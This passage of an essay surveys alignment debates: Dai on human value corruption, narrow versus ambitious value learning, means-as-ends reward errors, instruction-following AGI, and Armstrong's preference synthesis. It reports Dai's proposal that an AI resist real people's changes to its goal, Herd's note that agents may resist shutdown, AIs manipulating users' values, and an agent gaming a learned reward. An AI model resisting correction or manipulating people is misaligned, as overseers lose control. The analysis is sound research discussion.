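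He made this case in two essays in December 2018, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. He wrote two more on the subject in 2021 and 2022, and all four are listed first on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page.

### Why people may not be safe overseers

Machine learning models often fail under distributional shift, when the conditions of use differ from the training data. They are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model give a wrong answer. Dai pointed out that the brain also consists partly of modules that learn from data, and that nobody designed it with much foresight. He saw no reason to expect its judgements of value to be free of the same weaknesses.

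The comparison made him more pessimistic. He had thought of people as having something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. He came to think that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, surrounded by a lot of bad behaviour. Almost any large change to the world would take people out of that region, so a designer would find the bad behaviour harder to avoid than rare bugs. He suggested that many ineffective charities already exploit a weakness of this kind by satisfying the part of the brain that estimates how much we are helping others, while helping very little.

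One commenter asked how a person's values could be in error. A program that labels a cat as a dog is wrong about the cat, but what are values supposed to match, if not themselves? Dai had no formal answer, but said that if our judgements about alien situations are essentially random, it doesn't seem right to treat them as our real values and maximise them. The commenter expected to be indifferent between two alien situations rather than rank them at random, and added that basic values are arbitrary anyway. Dai thought some are less arbitrary than others. For example, a value learned in childhood about familiar situations seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain.

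The commenter's question matters because Dai needs some standard other than a person's verdict to call that verdict a failure. He left open whether morality is objective. If it isn't, the standard has to be something like what the person would value under better conditions, so Dai's argument already relies on idealised values.

### Unintended and deliberate corruption

Dai's first concern was AI systems that mean well. They could give people so much power, or such strange surroundings, that their moral development would not keep up. They could invent pleasures that part of a person's motivation can't resist, much more addictive than video games or social media. If a user asked for help with a moral question, an AI could sincerely offer an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

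Trying to find out what people most want could itself cause harm, because it may amount to a search for adversarial examples. Suppose an AI predicts how a person would rate each possible future, and each rating is the future's true value plus an independent error. True values and errors are normally distributed around zero, and true values have a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 1,000 familiar futures and 3 for a million unfamiliar ones. The best-rated familiar future scores about 3.3 and is worth about 3.2, while the best-rated unfamiliar future scores about 15.4 but is worth only about 1.5. The AI chooses the unfamiliar future, even though nobody set out to deceive the person, because a large search finds the futures she overrates most.

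Another comment pointed out that a sufficiently intelligent AI would presumably know about this problem. Dai answered that its users might not care much about it, and that under some designs the AI would care no more than they did. He did care, but he still could not see how an AI should protect him. It might face choices it could not make alone and not know how to ask him about them safely. If it was very cautious, it would be paralysed or make many poor decisions, but if it wasn't cautious enough, it could corrupt him while trying hard not to. This complicates the *Value Learning* series' remedy for unfamiliar situations, which was to keep asking people for feedback.

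Dai also raised the problem of deliberate manipulation. In a world with many AI systems, their owners will have reasons to change other people's values to their own advantage, even if the victims lose more than the owners gain. He thought attack would be easier than defence. An attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values or begun to behave in ways more useful to the attacker, so an AI can learn from its successes. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, which nobody knows how to do reliably. People could refuse all contact with the outside world, but they would also lose the conversations through which they develop morally.

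He also expected the contest to favour people with simple, fixed values. Somebody who cares only about the glory of his god can tell his AI to block any message that might change his mind, while somebody who is unsure what matters has to keep listening. One reply was that this looked like a special case of conflict between powerful AI systems, and that avoiding such conflict altogether might be more important. Dai said AI systems might settle their conflicts by merging, but he expected the terms to reflect each side's strength before the merger, which would again put uncertain people at a disadvantage.

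Unintended corruption bears more directly on the retreat from ambitious value learning than deliberate manipulation does, because it would arise even if a narrow assistant worked as intended and had no rivals. An AI with a learned utility function would not prevent deliberate manipulation either, unless it could also protect people from other people's AIs.

Even an AI that never influenced anyone's opinions could make matters worse by speeding up the wrong kind of progress. Dai imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which somebody builds an aligned AI that is excellent at developing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody had nuclear weapons, but if several countries had access to the AI, the weapons would arrive sooner relative to other advances. He worried that several approaches to alignment would similarly speed up technology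 more than philosophy.

### The wish to be certain about God

An example in the discussion under Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* shows how fulfilling a person's present wishes can stop him from forming different ones later. A man would make himself permanently certain that God exists if he could. He can't, so he keeps thinking and eventually gives up the wish. If he had an assistant that could change his beliefs on request, he would become certain and never reconsider.

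This case is harder for the narrow approach than the widow's treatment for grief, because she objected beforehand, whereas he asks for the change, accepts it and never regrets it. His behaviour, statements and feelings all indicate that the assistant should go ahead. Of Armstrong's four families of methods, only an idealised procedure could give a different answer.

Even the idealised procedure can give the wrong answer if it begins at the wrong time. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano suggested judging outcomes by what a person would conclude after long deliberation, with an assistant to prevent whatever that person would recognise as an error. But a man who believes in God may regard doubt as an error, in which case the assistant would help him get rid of it. If he began deliberating after that, he would still believe in God however long he took, and would probably approve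 of having lost his doubts. If he had begun while he still had them, he might have concluded the opposite.

A defender of the narrow approach could have the assistant refuse to make permanent changes to anyone's beliefs. That rule seems sensible, but it conflicts with what the man wants now, so it has to be justified by something other than his present wishes.

The example will mainly persuade people who think that losing the wish was progress. A believer could describe the same events as an assistant failing to protect a man's faith. In a later discussion of religious values, one participant worried that AI systems would lock people into their current beliefs because those people seemed to value faith. Another objected that religious people have a very different idea of how an AI should guide them, and might want it to promote faith over reason and revelation over empirical evidence. This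 participant thought that an AI that instead promoted values approved by a powerful elite would be the most powerful system of indoctrination ever built.

Shah conceded part of the point in the discussion under another essay by Christiano, *Clarifying "AI alignment"*. If an AI's operators did not think they needed to work out how to do philosophy well, he was very pessimistic that the AI would realise they did and help them anyway. The only way he could imagine was to program in the right utility function, which seemed "hopelessly doomed". If the operators did want to work on philosophy, he thought they could make progress, provided they had enough time and did not have to worry about food and disease. A well-motivated AI could wait for their decisions and bring up arguments they had not considered. His optimism therefore depends on users already wanting to reflect, so it does not extend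 to the man who wants permanent certainty.

### Idealised people in the series itself

The *Value Learning* series also relies on idealisation. Its conclusion says that the "human" who gives an AI feedback is shorthand for something known to share our values, such as idealised humans. Christiano did something similar in *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, where he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what that person wanted. When Dai asked what "wants" covered, Christiano said he meant a hard-to-define idealisation and agreed that the word might be misleading.

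The two sides therefore disagree less about whether idealised values matter than about how an AI should use them. In *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, Dai proposed that an AI's final goal should refer to what a group of idealised people would conclude. These might be simulated people in a familiar and supportive environment, where nobody outside could manipulate them. Simulating them would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would initially learn from real people as a means to that goal. Once it was powerful enough, it could work out the idealised people's conclusions directly, even if the real people had become corrupted by then.

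Shah was initially inclined to trust real people more than idealised ones, because real people would have experienced the situations they were judging. He cited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it. Christiano replied that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. Dai added that they would not have to face strange experiences before they were ready, and Shah withdrew the objection.

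A serious drawback of Dai's proposal is that it conflicts with corrigibility. He said that the AI should resist any attempt by real people to change its final goal, since they might become corrupted in ways it could not yet detect. Dai accepted that corrigibility and safety were in some ways opposed. One reply was that an AI could be corrigible by an idealised person instead of a real one. But if the AI is wrong about the idealised person, it will also be wrong about which corrections to accept, and the real people who notice will not be able to stop it.

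Shah hoped to avoid much of this difficulty by training the people who supervise an AI. Christiano pointed out that in his own scheme, some people train the AI and others are the users it then helps. Designers can choose and prepare the trainers carefully, but they can't replace the users with experts, because the AI is supposed to help the users get what they want. For the users, he suggested research into what corrupts human values, AI systems that are better at helping people clarify their wishes, and safer default settings in technologies that might manipulate them.

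### Whether to trust reasoning or instinct

Shah thought the analogy with trained models was weaker than it seemed. He fully expected people's quick judgements of value to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments. But people can also reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge, so they should be able to notice when a case is unfamiliar. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in, whereas adversarial examples fool current models with inputs very close to their training data.

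Dai granted that reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements if people had enough time and friendly company, though perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it. In the short run reasoning is often wrong, and he thought some arguments could be extremely persuasive but mistaken. Shah agreed on balance.

The commenter cousin_it held almost the opposite view to Shah's. He thought reflection was dangerous because it can lead people in any direction, and that instinct was the safeguard. For example, a person may have a grand theory that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, while her gut tells her that killing so many people is wrong.

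Dai replied that gut reactions come from a narrow range of experience. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem conscious. May the player shut it down? Does it matter whether she saves the game first, if she never intends to resume it, or whether identical creatures exist in another copy of the game? Leaving the game running is not a safe default either, since it may waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

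Instinct is little help here, but a simple theory may not be much better. One commenter applied the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea that the great wrong is to irreversibly destroy unique knowledge and experience. Dai imagined two creatures on isolated computers, where one creature can destroy the other for a small reward. The theory seems to permit the killing, because the first creature never had access to the second and so loses no knowledge. Dai thought the theory left out whether the creatures were conscious and whether their experiences were good or bad.

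He concluded that instinct and reasoning should act as checks on each other. This protects people only when the two fail differently. They can fail together, as in motivated reasoning, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai cited Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as possible cases in which people had already exploited such failures, and expected the check to do worse against a more powerful manipulator. Shah had heard from other researchers about a similar problem in machine learning, where adversarial examples tend to work on several different deep learning models, so combining the models mostly doesn't help.

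### How urgent the problem is

Christiano agreed that people can behave badly in unfamiliar situations, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He left these problems out of his definition of alignment because he thought they were much less urgent than building an AI that tries to help, and likely to need very different techniques. A term that covered every problem would make it harder to work on them separately or compare their importance.

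Shah supported the division because an AI that was trying to help seemed much less likely to cause human extinction. He thought such an AI should also realise that it ought to help people understand their values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they did. Dai answered that the AI might want to help but be unable to. He also thought it would need to know a lot about people's values to tell which actions were drastic or irreversible in the relevant sense. Armstrong made a similar point about low-impact AI.

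Dai thought that well-motivated AI corrupting human values posed an existential risk (a risk of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) comparable to that from badly motivated AI. He put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within 20 subjective years. He admitted that he wasn't sure how to argue for these figures with Christiano, so they are best read as a measure of his concern.

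Christiano sketched a possible argument for idealised values. The changes of a single generation might reduce the value of the future by 50%, and there was perhaps a 50% chance that AI would speed up such changes far more than it improved people's understanding of how to prevent them. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of 25% for one generation's worth of change. That figure holds only if human values are as sensitive to their surroundings as the argument assumes, and he gave no probability for that.

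He was not convinced that research on the problem would help enough. If designers could build aligned AI, a person could reflect in isolation, at her own pace, and take control of her resources once she was ready. He thought most people don't care much about how their values change, and that better theory wouldn't change this. He estimated that work on the problem was about a tenth as effective as work on AI motivation. Dai replied that if people cared so little, AI designers would have more influence over how people's values developed, which could make research more useful.

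Despite this, they roughly agreed on what to do. Dai guessed that about twenty people were working full-time on AI motivation and none on value corruption, and argued that even if value corruption were only a tenth as large a risk, it would justify two people. Christiano was happy with that ratio. He also accepted that nobody should use the definition of a term to decide which research matters most.

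### Ambitious value learning or better deliberation

Dai suggested solving the philosophical question of what a person's values really are and building the answer into an AI, so that it kept the right utility function even if its user became corrupted. This is a form of ambitious value learning. Dai also suggested making AI systems as good at philosophy as they are at technical work, so that a user could ask whether a new technology was likely to corrupt her or whether a moving argument was sound. This would improve her deliberation without requiring anyone to write down her values.

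The case for idealised values supports the second remedy more than the first. If people are unreliable judges in strange conditions, they are also unreliable sources of data there. An ambitious learner that studied the man who wanted certainty might record that wish as one of his values and preserve it after he would have given it up. The learner would need to know which of his judgements to trust, and Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that it can't work this out from behaviour alone. But better deliberation also needs some standard, because without one an assistant could not tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one.

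In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Dai raised a problem for both remedies. He worried that AI researchers imagine people as unsure about morality and willing to reason their way to better views, when only a small minority are like this. He drew on the journalist Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which presents much of moral life as competition for standing within a group. If most people's morality works this way, more intelligence and time might only make them better at competing. But Storr's account of human motives is broad, and it does not show what people would do with much more security and better advice.

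Dai's 2022 essay *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* asks whether an AI's values would have to be exactly right. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process moves towards the same end. Christiano had made a similar argument about corrigibility. He argued that an AI with only a rough understanding of its overseer's preferences would still know that she wanted it to understand them better, and so would help to improve the approximation. If reflection on values works in the same way, people and machines that begin with somewhat mistaken values could correct them, and designers would not need a complete utility function in advance. But if cousin_it is right that reflection can lead anywhere, a small initial difference could grow, and longer deliberation would not remove it.

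## Whether "narrow value learning" names a definite category

Christiano and Shah both defended narrow value learning, but they defined it differently, so it is not always clear which systems the objections apply to. Christiano defined it by what a machine learns, namely people's instrumental goals and subgoals. In his essay on Arbital, a narrow learner may correct errors that its user would recognise as errors, but it does not try to pursue "wildly different short-term goals" to serve her long-term values better.

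In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah (2019) defined narrow value learning by how a machine behaves, as doing what people want in a limited domain. He did not expect a narrow learner to cope with new circumstances. He avoided defining narrow learning by the preferences a machine infers because he wanted to include systems that behave well without explicitly representing anyone's preferences. The simplest of these uses imitation learning, in which a machine copies its supervisor and so can do no better than she does. A machine can also learn from her judgements of its behaviour, and can then surpass her, since people can often judge a performance they could not give themselves.

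A commenter noticed that the two definitions cover different systems. Shah's includes imitators and approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action their overseer would rate most highly, but the commenter thought Christiano's excluded both. Christiano's own wording supports this reading. He remarked that his arguments for the narrow approach mostly resembled the reasons why approval-directed agents or direct mimicry might work, which suggests that he saw these as related but separate approaches.

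Shah replied that he had reused the term intentionally, because both definitions seemed to him to point at the same thing. He would have counted imitators under Christiano's definition too, since a sufficiently good one would have to learn instrumental goals to work well in its domain. This is plausible for a machine that imitates someone arranging meetings in varied circumstances, which could hardly succeed without tracking what she is trying to achieve. But then whether an imitator meets Christiano's definition depends on how skilled it is. A crude program that repeats her keystrokes would count as narrow value learning under Shah's definition but not Christiano's, and with enough training the same program would count under both.

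| System | Christiano: learns instrumental goals and subgoals | Shah: behaves as wanted in some domain |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Only if good imitation requires learning the goals behind the actions | Yes, up to the supervisor's own level |
| IRL from demonstrations | Yes, if the inferred reward captures what the person was trying to do | Yes, in situations like those demonstrated |
| Learning from human comparisons | Partly, since the learned reward may mix means with ends | Yes, and it may outperform the supervisor |
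| Assistant that helps with life goals | Yes for the plans she already has, no if it replaces them to serve her deeper aims | Yes, but in a very general domain |

Even where both definitions give the same answer, the systems can behave differently. Suppose a lawyer spends half her mornings answering routine letters and half negotiating, and a machine can predict how she writes letters but not how she negotiates. One commenter's argument implies that an imitator will write letters half the time and produce nonsense the other half. An IRL learner will infer that letters are reasonably worthwhile because she writes them, and will write only letters.

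Shah ranked narrow value learners by how general their domain is, from a program that works out what food he likes, to one that works out his life goals and helps him achieve them, to a system that behaves well in every possible situation. The last causes more trouble for the category than the first. Shah admitted, calling it annoying, that this last system is equivalent to ambitious value learning plus some way of producing the behaviour that the learned values call for.

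"Narrow" could be a useful word without having a sharp boundary, like many words that describe part of a scale, but the arguments for narrow learning rely on different parts of the scale. Narrow learning looks safe because a supervisor can judge how well a machine schedules meetings. It looks sufficient because a machine might also learn things as general as keeping people in control of their AI systems, which a supervisor can't judge nearly as easily.

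Another reader of the series had thought the distinction between ambitious and narrow value learning was about scope, but then thought that Shah was using it to describe how much feedback a system needs. The reader proposed separating the two, which gives four kinds of system. One kind, for example, would try to learn all of a person's values while still depending on her corrections. Shah answered that he had meant that the need for feedback follows from narrowness. A machine that has learned only instrumental values and acts on its own for centuries needs continuing feedback because those values will change.

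### Armstrong's criterion

Armstrong had suggested a different test in an earlier discussion of learning processes that an AI cannot influence. When a commenter asked whether he meant ambitious or narrow value learning, Armstrong replied that narrow learning gives the same result in many counterfactual situations, while ambitious learning depends much more on the details of the counterfactual. The commenter did not understand this, and Armstrong promised a later post on counterfactuals.

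Suppose a learner asks someone whether her dentist's appointment should clash with her sister's wedding. She would say no almost regardless of how her past year had gone. If it asks how much the welfare of insects should count, her answer may depend on which arguments she happened to hear first. The learner therefore has a stable answer to discover in the first case, but perhaps not in the second. The commenter had similarly argued that many narrow values probably exist already and IRL should be able to recover them, while preferences about the distant future probably don't exist in enough detail to act on.

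This criterion explains why narrow learning should be easier, but it sorts values differently from the other two definitions. Avoiding severe pain is a terminal goal for most people, yet it would count as narrow because they would dislike such pain however their lives had gone. Taste in food, Shah's example of a very narrow domain, is stable if we vary only the events of last week and much less so if we vary where a person grew up. The classification therefore depends on which counterfactuals we consider, and Armstrong did not say in his short reply how to choose them.

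Later in the same discussion, the commenter admitted confusing ambitious values with terminal ones. They now took ambitious values to be coherent preferences about how the universe should be in the long run, and narrow values to be things like having a nice time at the moment or staying in control of one's AI systems. Either kind could be instrumental or terminal. If that is right, Christiano's definition, which relies on instrumental goals, distinguishes the two kinds incorrectly.

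The commenter also doubted that a machine could pursue the instrumental goals of people less intelligent than itself, because those goals would look incoherent to it. Suppose a man wants a supplement only because he thinks it protects his heart, and his assistant knows that it does nothing. Buying the pills would serve his subgoal but not his health. One solution would be to always keep the overseer smarter than the learner, but then the learner cannot be the superintelligence people worry about.

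### Dollars, options and resources

When Shah reposted Christiano's essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter asked related questions about how a narrow learner would work mathematically, and in particular how it would notice that an instrumental goal had stopped being useful. For example, the commenter would stop valuing US dollars if dollars could no longer buy anything, but how would a machine that had learned to value dollars know to do the same?

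Shah said that by default the learner wouldn't stay in line with what its user wanted, and that somebody would have to do extra work to keep it there. He knew of no research on this problem and no general theory of learning instrumental values. He hoped to study a model in which a human and a machine share a reward that only the human knows, and that changes over time for outside reasons. He acknowledged that such a model would be wrong about how people actually change.

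The commenter then asked who was supposed to notice the change. After a large devaluation, an assistant might sell everything its user owned for dollars. If her flat is worth $300,000 and all prices then rise tenfold, buyers will offer $3 million for it. An assistant that still gives each dollar its old value will treat the offer as a large gain, although the money would only buy back the same flat. If the user has to foresee this and supply new training data beforehand, she is doing the difficult part herself.

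Shah thought that the machine could probably work out when it needed more data. The commenter asked what it would do if its user was asleep. Shah imagined the user's priorities shifting slightly, so that errors would build up if they were never corrected, rather than a sudden change that made the old goals catastrophic. In the meantime, the machine could carry on as before and, where it was unsure, preserve option value by avoiding closing off choices its user might later want.

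This reply covers gradual drift but not the devaluation. It also depends on the machine knowing which options matter. The commenter compared this to a large multiplication table, which is a mass of unconnected facts unless you understand multiplication. If we know somebody's terminal goals, we can work out which options are worth keeping open. A narrow learner does not know them, so it might have to learn the value of each option separately and would generalise badly to new ones.

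Shah answered that keeping options open is a good policy for anyone trying to help a person while unsure what she wants. The commenter objected that the machine has no intuitive idea of helping someone, only an algorithm for narrow value learning. Shah said that by "help" he had meant pursuing her goals as that algorithm determined them. He thought that uncertainty about long-term instrumental goals, such as gaining resources to influence the future, might be enough to make a machine keep options open. With a short enough time horizon, though, it might do better to pursue the most likely goal. He asked readers to treat most of this as speculation.

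The commenter asked why a machine that can learn long-term instrumental goals can't learn terminal ones too. Shah saw philosophical difficulties in learning all terminal goals exactly. He did not object to a machine trying, provided it allowed for the fact that he did not yet know his own terminal goals. He did know some of his long-term instrumental goals.

The commenter next pointed out that learning to "acquire resources" can mean two things. A machine could learn a list of resources and how much its user values each one in circumstances it has seen before. That would be fairly easy, but the list would be of little use in a new environment. Or it could learn the general concept, so that it could recognise new resources and decide how to trade them against one another. But the right exchange rate depends on what the resources are for. Someone would give up a gold watch for a bottle of water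 when lost in a desert, but not at home. The commenter doubted that a machine could work out such rates without at least a rough idea of its user's ultimate aims.

Shah had the general version in mind and thought it reasonable to imagine a machine about as good at this as people are. The commenter replied that people manage it because they already have a fairly good idea of one another's terminal values. Shah agreed that he expected the machine to have learned something about those values too. It could at least predict that we don't want to die, that we want conscious experience to continue, and that we probably prefer happiness to suffering. But it could not turn this knowledge into a function to maximise directly.

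That was a substantial concession, because the general kind of narrow learner now needs some knowledge of the ends it was supposed to do without. It still differs from an ambitious learner in how it uses that knowledge. The commenter compared it to a human assistant who knows roughly what her boss ultimately wants but doesn't set out to maximise it. Shah said that most of his hope could probably be described as using narrow value learning to build "an algorithmic implementation of corrigibility". He much preferred that description to any other so far, though it still seemed slightly wrong in a way he could not identify. He also said he had left these hopes out of the series because they were much vaguer than the rest of it.

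### When a machine treats means as ends

The exchange about dollars suggested that instrumental goals are hard to use without knowing what they are for. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical example of how bad the results can be without that knowledge. In its opening illustration, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

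Their formal example has three states. In the common state, nothing happens and the reward is 0. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1, because getting to the end requires some sacrifice. The terminal goal has a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From the instrumental goal it can stay put or move to the terminal goal, and from the terminal goal it returns to the common state. The human wants the highest long-run average reward.

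Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends 100 steps on average in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal +5 instead of −1, because people tend to approve of being there.

| What the agent does | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
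|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Moves on to the terminal goal every time | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

The agent that maximises the learned reward stays at the instrumental goal forever, which is the worst it could do for the human. It stays because it can collect the +5 there at every step, even though +5 is only a twentieth of the reward at the terminal goal.

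To measure the error, Marklund and colleagues distinguish the reward of a state from its value, which is roughly the reward somebody can expect from there onwards, compared with the long-run average. The instrumental goal has a low reward and a high value because the terminal goal comes next. They treat a learned reward as a mixture, up to a change of scale and a constant:

learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

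Here β is the degree to which the learner confuses means with ends. In the numerical example, the agent stays at the instrumental goal once β exceeds about 0.02. Their first theorem states that for any fixed minimum of β, however small, the agent stays there if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They also show how this confusion can arise from human comparisons. A standard method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the clip containing more reward. But people may also consider where each clip leaves the agent. If they judge clips this way, and the clips are single steps from the same starting point, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant (β = 1). With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of the reward and the value function.

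This result is awkward for Christiano's definition. A machine that learned a person's instrumental goals perfectly, and then treated them as a reward to maximise, would be making exactly this error. If it learned that its user wants dollars, it might keep accumulating them and never let her spend any. Marklund and colleagues show that rewarding a machine for useful steps does not guarantee that it will do the task as a person would.

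The result does not show that narrow learning usually fails. The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards not to fit their exact definition. They think similar trouble is likely where states with high reward are hard to revisit and some state with high value but low reward is easy to revisit. They cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high on the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung and never finished the level. The experiment is evidence of the mechanism, though it comes from a game with nothing at stake.

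A narrow learner that keeps asking its users for feedback might not stay stuck, because somebody would notice. Marklund and colleagues discuss a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Good therapy gradually increases how long a patient can resist a compulsion. A machine rewarded for each short success could repeat the short exercises indefinitely and never cure anyone. A responsible company would correct this once it noticed, but the machine might then get stuck on another intermediate step. How serious the problem is depends on how easily people can notice each failure, and Marklund and colleagues offer no data on that.

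Some forms of information about means are harmless. Earlier work by Knox and colleagues reportedly found that a machine can safely use as its reward a measure of how much worse each action is than the best one available. Staying on the ladder would then lose points at every step. But in experiments, agents trained on approximations of this measure did poorly. An exact version would also already identify the best action in every situation, which is much more information than a list of someone's subgoals.

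### Instruction-following as a replacement

Some later writers dropped the division between narrow and ambitious value learning. In May 2024 Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, proposed dividing goals for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by whether the machine follows instructions or human values. His *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* describes an agent whose central goal is to do what a particular person says. The agent learns what she tends to mean by her words and checks with her before doing anything consequential. Herd contrasted this with value learning of every kind, in which a machine learns what she wants and does it.

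His example was a perfect employee who is certain that his boss, deep down, wants a holiday, but who still doesn't arrange a month's cover for her duties without asking first. This employee might be very general on Shah's scale, since he knows his boss's life goals. But he is clearly an instruction-follower under Herd's division, because knowing what she wants does not give him permission to act on it.

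Herd's division therefore captures what Shah had difficulty naming. Herd regarded instruction-following as a subset of corrigibility in Christiano's broad sense, so his proposal starts roughly where Shah's exchange with the commenter ended. But in that exchange Shah had relied on the idea of a machine trying to help someone, while Herd did not want to make helpfulness his agent's goal, because the agent would then have to decide for itself what counted as helpful.

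A machine that follows instructions still has to decide what counts as following them. One commenter argued that the real target is to do what the person's values imply she means, so that following instructions perfectly amounts to having her values. Another was less sure, because there are several reasonable ways to interpret a person. Someone who keeps failing to give up smoking may want to stop but smoke by mistake, or may want to smoke but feel social pressure to stop. A defender of Herd's proposal accepted that there was a continuum from simple obedience to complete understanding, but argued that instruction-following tolerates errors better because the person can explain what she meant and the machine can ask.

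The dollars example shows how much this helps. Suppose a user tells her assistant to look after her savings, and then prices rise tenfold. An instruction-follower that checks with her before any large sale won't sell her flat while she is asleep. But to recognise that the sale needs checking, or that her savings need moving before she wakes, it must have some idea of what she wants the money for. Herd's division replaces the vague category with a clearer one about who decides, but the assistant still needs to understand people's ends.

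In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd pointed out that an agent that cares only about its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. He suggested making the next instruction more important than the current one, but then the agent has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it could not follow instructions afterwards. So he added a higher-ranking standing order to shut down when told to, and said that the arrangement felt like "a clumsy hack". He also noted that developers were already training models simultaneously to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, solve hard problems and predict text. A model that refuses some of its user's instructions on ethical grounds is partly following values that somebody else chose, so it does not fit neatly on either side of his division.

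## Armstrong's attempt to synthesise preferences into a utility function

Armstrong had helped to prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants, but he kept trying to build a utility function from human preferences. He thought people already shared many of the normative assumptions that the theorem had shown to be necessary. In a reply to a comment on his 2018 post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he wrote that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias, not a preference, and agrees that people are less rational when drunk. They even tend to agree on the exceptions, such as when drink suppresses an irrational social phobia. If people distinguish wishes from mistakes in roughly the same way, designers could build those shared judgements into an AI and leave most of the remaining work to it.

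Armstrong also wanted a resolution of the contradictions in human values that was complete but merely adequate, because he thought people had tried to resolve them "too well and too elegantly". Some had produced complete theories that ignore most of what people care about, such as hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain. Others had studied a tiny part of the problem in great depth, as in the literature on trolley problems. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* requires that the result not be disastrous by the person's present values, and that any strong value she holds strongly influence it unless her other values firmly oppose this.

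In June 2019 Armstrong published a fuller plan, *Research Agenda v0.9*. The Future of Life Institute's podcast page *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of IRL in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions and the method of synthesis. He gave it at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches. He saw no large conceptual holes in it, but remarked that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference could have said the same about their plan to develop AI over a summer.

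### From partial preferences to one function

Armstrong's plan starts from partial preferences. A person has a partial preference when, in her own mental model, she prefers one situation to another that differs in one respect. For example, she might wish to be rich rather than poor, or not want to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly she holds it compared with her other preferences.

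Mental models are part of how the brain works, so a theorem about behaviour doesn't cover them. But knowing how the brain works isn't enough to determine preferences either, as Armstrong's example of an agent with two buttons had shown. To get past this, Armstrong chose to count certain features of mental models as preferences. He acknowledged that this was a normative assumption that nothing in the universe compels us to make.

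A person has only a few of these models in mind at any moment, so the AI must work out how she would answer questions nobody has asked her. Asking a question can create a preference, and a long conversation can create extreme ones. Armstrong therefore allowed only "one-step hypotheticals", which are short questions that don't put her in an unusual state of mind. They may concern heaven, hell or conscious plants, but answers about such extreme cases get less weight because her concepts may not apply coherently to them.

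Next, the AI has to connect the symbols in her models to the world. Something in her brain stands for "rich", and Armstrong proposed to find it by checking which internal variables predict external ones, such as how much money she has. A rough match is enough in ordinary situations, where related concepts vary together. But a search through enough complicated variables will find some that match by chance, so the AI also needs a way to avoid overfitting.

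The AI then groups similar preferences and extends each group to all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged might become an aversion to violence and theft everywhere. Some concepts don't extend well. For example, "natural" products are hard to define in a world of very advanced technology, but people who prefer them usually think of them as healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and the AI could extend those ideas instead.

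Once it has put the extended preferences on a common scale, the AI adds them up. For a person H, this gives

U_H = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U₁ to Uₙ are the extended preferences and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. Armstrong expected the sum to produce compromises, because preferences are rarely completely opposed. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for example, could combine charity work with aggressive online games. For preferences about what kind of person to be, he suggested that a smoothed minimum might work better than a sum. With a sum, becoming much braver could make up for becoming dishonest, but with a minimum it could not.

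People also have preferences about their preferences, which Armstrong called meta-preferences. Someone may want to be more generous than she is, for example. The AI combines the meta-preferences first and uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the ordinary preferences, but a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not override a strong love for a particular person. People can also have views about the synthesis itself. A philosopher, for instance, may want simple principles to count for more. At the end, the designers or the AI check whether the function would lead to disaster, using considerations that would be hard to express as ordinary preferences.

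The resulting function is not an idealised version of the person. Armstrong wrote that if she is bigoted or selfish, the function will reflect that. But the process corrects her factual errors. If she wants to date someone only because she wrongly thinks it will make her happy and respected, the AI should serve her wish to be happy and respected and steer her away from the relationship.

This makes the agenda less ambitious than CEV and easier to apply to some of the earlier cases. The widow's objection to the treatment for grief counts, and her contentment the next morning doesn't, because the function describes what she wants now. The case of the man who wants to be certain that God exists is harder. His wish counts as a present preference unless it depends on a factual error, so the AI may have to decide whether God exists before it can decide what he wants.

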